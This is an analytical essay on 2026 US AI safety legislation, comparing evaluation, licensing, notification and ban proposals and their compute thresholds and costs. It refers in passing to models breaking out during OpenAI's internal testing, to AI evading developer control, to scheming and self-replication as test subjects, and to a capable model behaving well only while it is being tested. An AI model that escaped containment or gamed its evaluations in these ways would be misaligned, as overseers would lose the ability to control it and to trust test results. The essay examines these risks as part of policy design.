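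The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In Shavell's terms, liability penalizes developers for harms that the testers miss, but it deters little if the harm exceeds what the company could pay. An earlier outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

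The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, testing would begin in September 2028. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train at passage would take only about 2 × 10^25 by then, so any compute threshold in the law would be out of date before testing began.

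The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both development and deployment (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*). But according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers had to publish a report on each new model "before or when" deploying it, so officials could receive the report on the day of release, with no time to act on it. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use, and the largest were subject to private verifiers that the Commerce Department would license. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

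The July version would have displaced the state laws of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in the words of Representative Scott Peters (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who doubted the legality of the June letter, had already objected that the sponsors' June draft would override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but for that reason worse than nothing as written.

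The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the June draft depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If the override of state laws took effect first, developers would be free of those laws before the federal system was operating. Under a licence requirement, the same delay would instead hold up every new model, because developers could not get approval without assessors.

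Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and the other two bills do not override them either. Her bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two of them are still talking.

### Older bills and Anthropic's draft

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have moved from licensing towards testing. The framework they published in 2023 would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body and get a licence from it. According to Blumenthal's office, the licence would have been conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead have the Department of Energy test models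 trained with more than 10^26 operations.

ObjectSecurity, a software security company, explains that the 2025 bill forbids deployment unless the developer complies with the programme. A developer therefore breaks the law by staying out of the tests, not by failing them. Under the bill text on Congress.wiki, the department would use the results, on matters such as self-replication and scheming, to recommend standards and licensing rules to Congress. Loss and colleagues' model favours a similar sequence, in which officials learn from filings before they settle the rules. The penalty is at least $1 million a day, while the July FRONTIER Act set $1 million as the maximum. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a year of violation at $1 million a day would cost 3.65% of revenue, slightly more than the European maximum for general-purpose models.

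In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed that developers give notice while building a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The review would cover only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. Romney introduced a bill that December, weeks before leaving the Senate, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Emergency powers have drawn support from both parties. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override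 of state laws.

Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

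On the public evidence, the June letter would probably have failed this test, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. A strict test protects developers and their customers against another unexplained shutdown. But the word "imminent" could exclude large, unlikely harms. A 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, ten times the draft's figure, yet an official might struggle to persuade a court that it is imminent.

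Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson said it reflected proposals the company had publicly advocated since June. It is understandable that a company would want to limit a power officials had just used against it, but the limits Anthropic chose would restrict officials in cases much more serious than its own.

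| Proposal | Who evaluates | If the government does nothing | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | The model may go ahead | A dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Release stays unlawful | Any release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff inside the company | Untested models wait | An unacceptably dangerous release or, in an emergency, any model |
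| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators | The model may go ahead | A model that poses one of the listed imminent risks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | Release stays unlawful until the developer complies | Release by a developer that has not complied |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | A new Department of AI | Release stays unlawful | Any release, and superintelligence altogether |

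The SAFE entry combines features of notification and licensing. As in a notification regime, the Commerce Secretary has to act to block a release. But government staff have to test first. As under a licence requirement, a developer would have to wait if testing fell behind, unless the final text lets it proceed after a deadline.

### Testing models before a company uses them

After the summer's escapes, internal use of models became one of the main points of dispute. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". Of the three December bills, SAFE comes closest to meeting that request.

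A review before release comes too late to prevent theft of a model's weights during months of internal use, or to keep a hidden flaw in the model out of the successor it helps build.

The July incident complicates the remedy because OpenAI's models broke out while the company was testing them. A law that required tests before internal use would have required the same activity during which the models broke out. Such a law also needs rules for the tests, such as how well the test environment must be sealed and who monitors it.

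A second difficulty is deciding when internal deployment starts, because a developer makes many versions of a model and an engineer may try one for only an afternoon. Suppose six companies each put one new version into internal use every month, and each review takes 2,000 hours. The 72 reviews a year would occupy about 75 full-time testers, compared with 12 to 19 if only public releases were reviewed and each company made two or three a year. If each tester cost $400,000 a year including equipment, the 75 testers would cost $30 million a year.

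Congress appropriated only $15 million for the government's testing centre, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). That was roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* points out. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay experts more than ordinary civil servants. That budget would comfortably cover 75 testers, though Congress can appropriate much less than it authorises.

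A narrower trigger would need fewer people. The law could require a test only when a company first lets a model change its own code base, run experiments without supervision or reach the internet. The danger depends more on these permissions than on the version number, and an evaluator working inside the company could check them in its access records. The July FRONTIER Act's duty to report risks from internal use would need even fewer people, but officials would depend on the company's own opinion of its model.

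### Limits on the speed of progress

Unlike the rules in the other fields, SAFE would also let the testing centre require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

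Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but a limit on them controls less. Suppose a company may increase its largest training run threefold each year. At the rate of algorithmic progress Ho and colleagues measured, each operation also becomes about 2.8 times as productive a year, so the effective increase is about 8.5-fold. If AI speeds up the research itself, effective growth will exceed the permitted growth by even more. That is a good reason to pair the limit with a rule on human oversight, as the draft does.

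A bound on capabilities would avoid this, but officials would need a way to measure them, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology, metrics for recursive self-improvement did not exist as of June. The developer would also have to test checkpoints during training and stop when one reached the limit, because capabilities are hard to predict.

California may act first. On 7 December state senators introduced a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Companies already use their models to write code and help design the next generation, so the moratorium's effect will depend on how much human involvement is enough for a system not to count as self-improving.

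### Proposals to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, were among those who endorsed the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in that Congress.

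In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not specify who would decide that these conditions had been met.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty a month later. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union requires a notice. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before they started. Any cluster with more computing capacity than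 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

These proposals define what they forbid in different ways. The Sanders and Casar bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If the first part means exceeding people at some tasks, it may already cover Mythos, which finds software flaws that human experts had missed. If it means exceeding them at everything, nobody could show that a system met the definition until someone had built it, and the same is true of the second part. A developer deciding whether a planned run was lawful would have to forecast the result, as virus researchers did under the words "reasonably anticipated", but could face prison for getting it wrong. MIRI's proposal avoids the need for a forecast by banning all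 large models, including many that would never come near superintelligence.

### What supporters of a ban argue

Supporters of a ban doubt that tests would find the danger. Fable 5 was tested at length before release, yet Amazon's researchers got around some of its safeguards within two days. This is evidence that testers miss things, though the bypass may not have mattered much. A model capable enough to threaten its developer's control might also recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case a clean result would mean little.

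Opponents of a ban can reply that it faces the same problem, because if nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, nobody can say which models count as superintelligence. This objection works against the Sanders and Casar definition but not against MIRI's, which doesn't require measuring ability. The drawback of MIRI's definition is that it makes the ban broader.

Ease of verification is another argument for a compute limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated 16-bit speed. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take almost five years to reach the 10^24 operations banned under MIRI's proposed treaty, so a developer could not quickly break the ban with one small hidden cluster. The same cluster would pass the treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 in 18 days, so the ban would be much easier to enforce than the duty to report. About 60 such clusters working together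 could reach the banned level in a month, if their owner could link them efficiently and nobody noticed the purchase of nearly a thousand chips.

A regulator reviewing notices has to judge what a model can do, and do so on time, whereas an inspector can count chips without making that judgment.

Most of the other arguments depend on the argument from irreversible error. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's result that uncertainty is a reason to let a project start holds only if someone can stop it later. A government can lift a mistaken ban, but people may be unable to correct a mistake once a system has escaped human control. Bans do tend to outlast their reasons, as the long pause on virus research suggests. But a few years of lost research is a much smaller error than the one that supporters of a ban want to prevent, provided the chance of that error is more than negligible. Much of the disagreement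 is about that probability, which no past case can settle.

### What supporters of notification argue

The main argument for notification is that it gives officials information. A ban enforced through chip monitoring, like MIRI's, would still give them more information about who owns computing power than any government has today, but less about what new models can do, because there would be few to study.

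Opponents of a ban also expect development to move. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and some American researchers and investors would go where the work was lawful, much as Manus moved to Singapore, though for other reasons. Supporters can partly answer this by pointing to export controls. Chinese companies say they are short of computing power, so an American pause would not give them the lead at once. But smugglers probably took more than 100,000 chips into China in a single year, which weakens this argument. A ban in one country gains some time, and its value depends on whether that country uses the time to get others to agree.

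It is harder to judge whether a company could hide a banned training run at home. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of people, any of whom could report it. Long prison terms give a company more reason to hide a run, but they also give employees more reason not to take part. Members of European cartels came forward mainly when informants could escape punishment, so a ban would probably need leniency and protection for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the July FRONTIER Act, objects that the bill created a confidential channel for reporting incidents but dropped the whistleblower protection that was in the June draft. A ban would need that protection even more, because regulators would receive no routine filings.

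A ban would also forgo some benefits of AI. Supporters say that people could keep the AI they have and that only superintelligence would be prohibited. That is true of the October 2025 statement but less true of a limit at 10^24 operations, which would also stop better medical or scientific models that pose no threat. A narrow ban would keep more of the benefits, but it again raises the problem of defining what is banned. Nobody has yet written a definition that is both narrow and checkable before training.

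### A ban above one line and notice below it

Some proposals combine more than one kind of rule. MIRI's proposed treaty would require reporting in a range below its ban threshold, and the Sanders and Casar bill would follow its pause with a licence. Treasury's rule on investment in China also has two tiers, notification and prohibition, but Treasury now wants to abandon them because a compute figure no longer identifies the advanced models.

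Compute thresholds for notification and prohibition would have to move toward each other over time. Suppose a law required notice for training runs above 10^25 operations and banned runs above 10^27. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, the ban threshold would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10^26 after two years to keep forbidding the same ability, and it would reach the notice threshold after about four and a half years. Regulators short of staff would want to raise the notice threshold, as France and Germany have urged in Europe, because more models cross it every year. Raising it would make the two thresholds meet sooner.

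Developers would also size training runs to fall just below the ban's threshold, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the chip export limits. Unlike the H20, though, these runs would still require a notice, so officials would know which ones to examine.

A better hybrid would require developers to notify the regulator before any training run above a compute threshold, test checkpoints during the run, and halt if one reached a listed ability, such as carrying out AI research without human help. Officials would know from the filings which runs to examine, and the ban would depend on what a model can do, which is closer to the danger than the number of operations used to train it. This approach depends on good tests, so anyone who thinks a dangerous model can fool them should prefer a low compute limit, at least until the tests improve.

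### When the evaluator is late

A licence can come close to notification if it lets the developer release a model when the evaluator misses a deadline. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for steps between inaction and the kind of shutdown that took two models offline for 18 days in June. A licensing deadline would be one way to create such a step.

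Whether it is wise to wait for a late review depends on what the review might find. If a new model is worth $50 million a week to its developer and users, and the evaluator is running six weeks late, waiting costs $300 million. If the worst likely harm is $1 billion, the figure in Anthropic's draft, waiting is worthwhile only if there is more than a 30% chance that the review would reveal and prevent it. If the harm could be $1 trillion, a chance above 0.03% is enough. A single default for all models would therefore be wrong for many of them.

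What happens when the government misses a review deadline could depend on how the model will be released. Automatic clearance is tolerable for a model that stays on the company's own servers if the government also has an emergency power like the one in SAFE. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so their release should require explicit approval. A model whose review is late could also go first to a small group of partners, as GPT-5.6 did.

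If a model could be released automatically once a review deadline passed, an AI evaluator would be tempted to extend the review, as investment screening offices do, or to object to a model it had not finished testing. A developer would gain by answering questions slowly if the review clock kept running. Stopping the clock only while the developer owes an answer, and publishing the total time from first filing to decision, would make either tactic easier to see.
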